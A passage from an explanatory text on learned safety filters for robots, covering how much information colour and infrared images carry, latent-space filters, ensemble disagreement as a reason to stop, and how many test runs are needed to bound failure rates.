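High classification accuracy can hide a lack of information in the images. A simple classifier judged whether the wax was too hot with 87 percent accuracy from colour images and 97 percent from infrared. The colour images provided an estimated 22 percent of the information needed to determine the label, and the infrared images 80 percent. Because most of the recorded states were safe, a classifier could be right most of the time while recognising few hot pans. Kim and colleagues improved the colour-only filter by using infrared images during training, but the filter became more cautious.

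A calibrated filter can compensate for missing information by refusing more actions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, the planner's latent state often failed to distinguish safe transitions from hazards. A separate latent state of 20 numbers, trained only on safety labels, distinguished them better. At the same rate of missed hazards, the filter that used this state refused about half as many safe actions as the filter that used the planner's.

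A safety filter that works from images may perform nearly as well as one given the system's true state, if the images show everything that matters. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), an image-based filter kept a simulated car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, and a filter given the car's true position and heading did so for 246.

### Reasons to stop and reasons to proceed

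Krogh and Vedelsby's identity implies that when ensemble members disagree, at least one is wrong, so disagreement is a reason to stop even if nobody has measured the true outcome. The identity also allows all members to agree and be wrong, so agreement is a reason to proceed only with outside evidence, such as measured errors in similar situations under the same policy.

Disagreement among the members is a good reason for caution when caution has little downside, but it doesn't prove danger, because their predictions may differ about something harmless. A robot arm can usually hold still over a stack of blocks, but a drone or a robot in mid-stride cannot simply stop. UPSi deals with this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which a known controller can keep the robot safe.

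The developers of these filters can defend their use while accepting that agreement proves nothing. In the block task, UNISafe prevented about half of the failures. A filter can reduce harm without catching every error, as long as its fallback actions cause fewer failures than it prevents. When it misses an error that all the ensemble members share, the robot is no worse off than it would be without a filter.

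The benefit can disappear if people trust the filter too much. If the filter halves the failure rate but operators run the robot three times as often, the number of failures rises by half. Operators also cannot use the members' agreement to anticipate the remaining failures, because the filter has already blocked the actions on which the members clearly disagree.

Engineers can measure the remaining risk by running the robot with its filter and counting failures. The infrared filter's 20 successes rule out failure probabilities above 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out probabilities above one in a thousand would take 2,995 independent ANYmal runs without a fall, the same as the number of unanimous approvals calculated earlier. At 20 seconds per run, that is about 17 hours of walking. These runs sample the real environment, unlike approvals from trained networks, but only under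 the test conditions.
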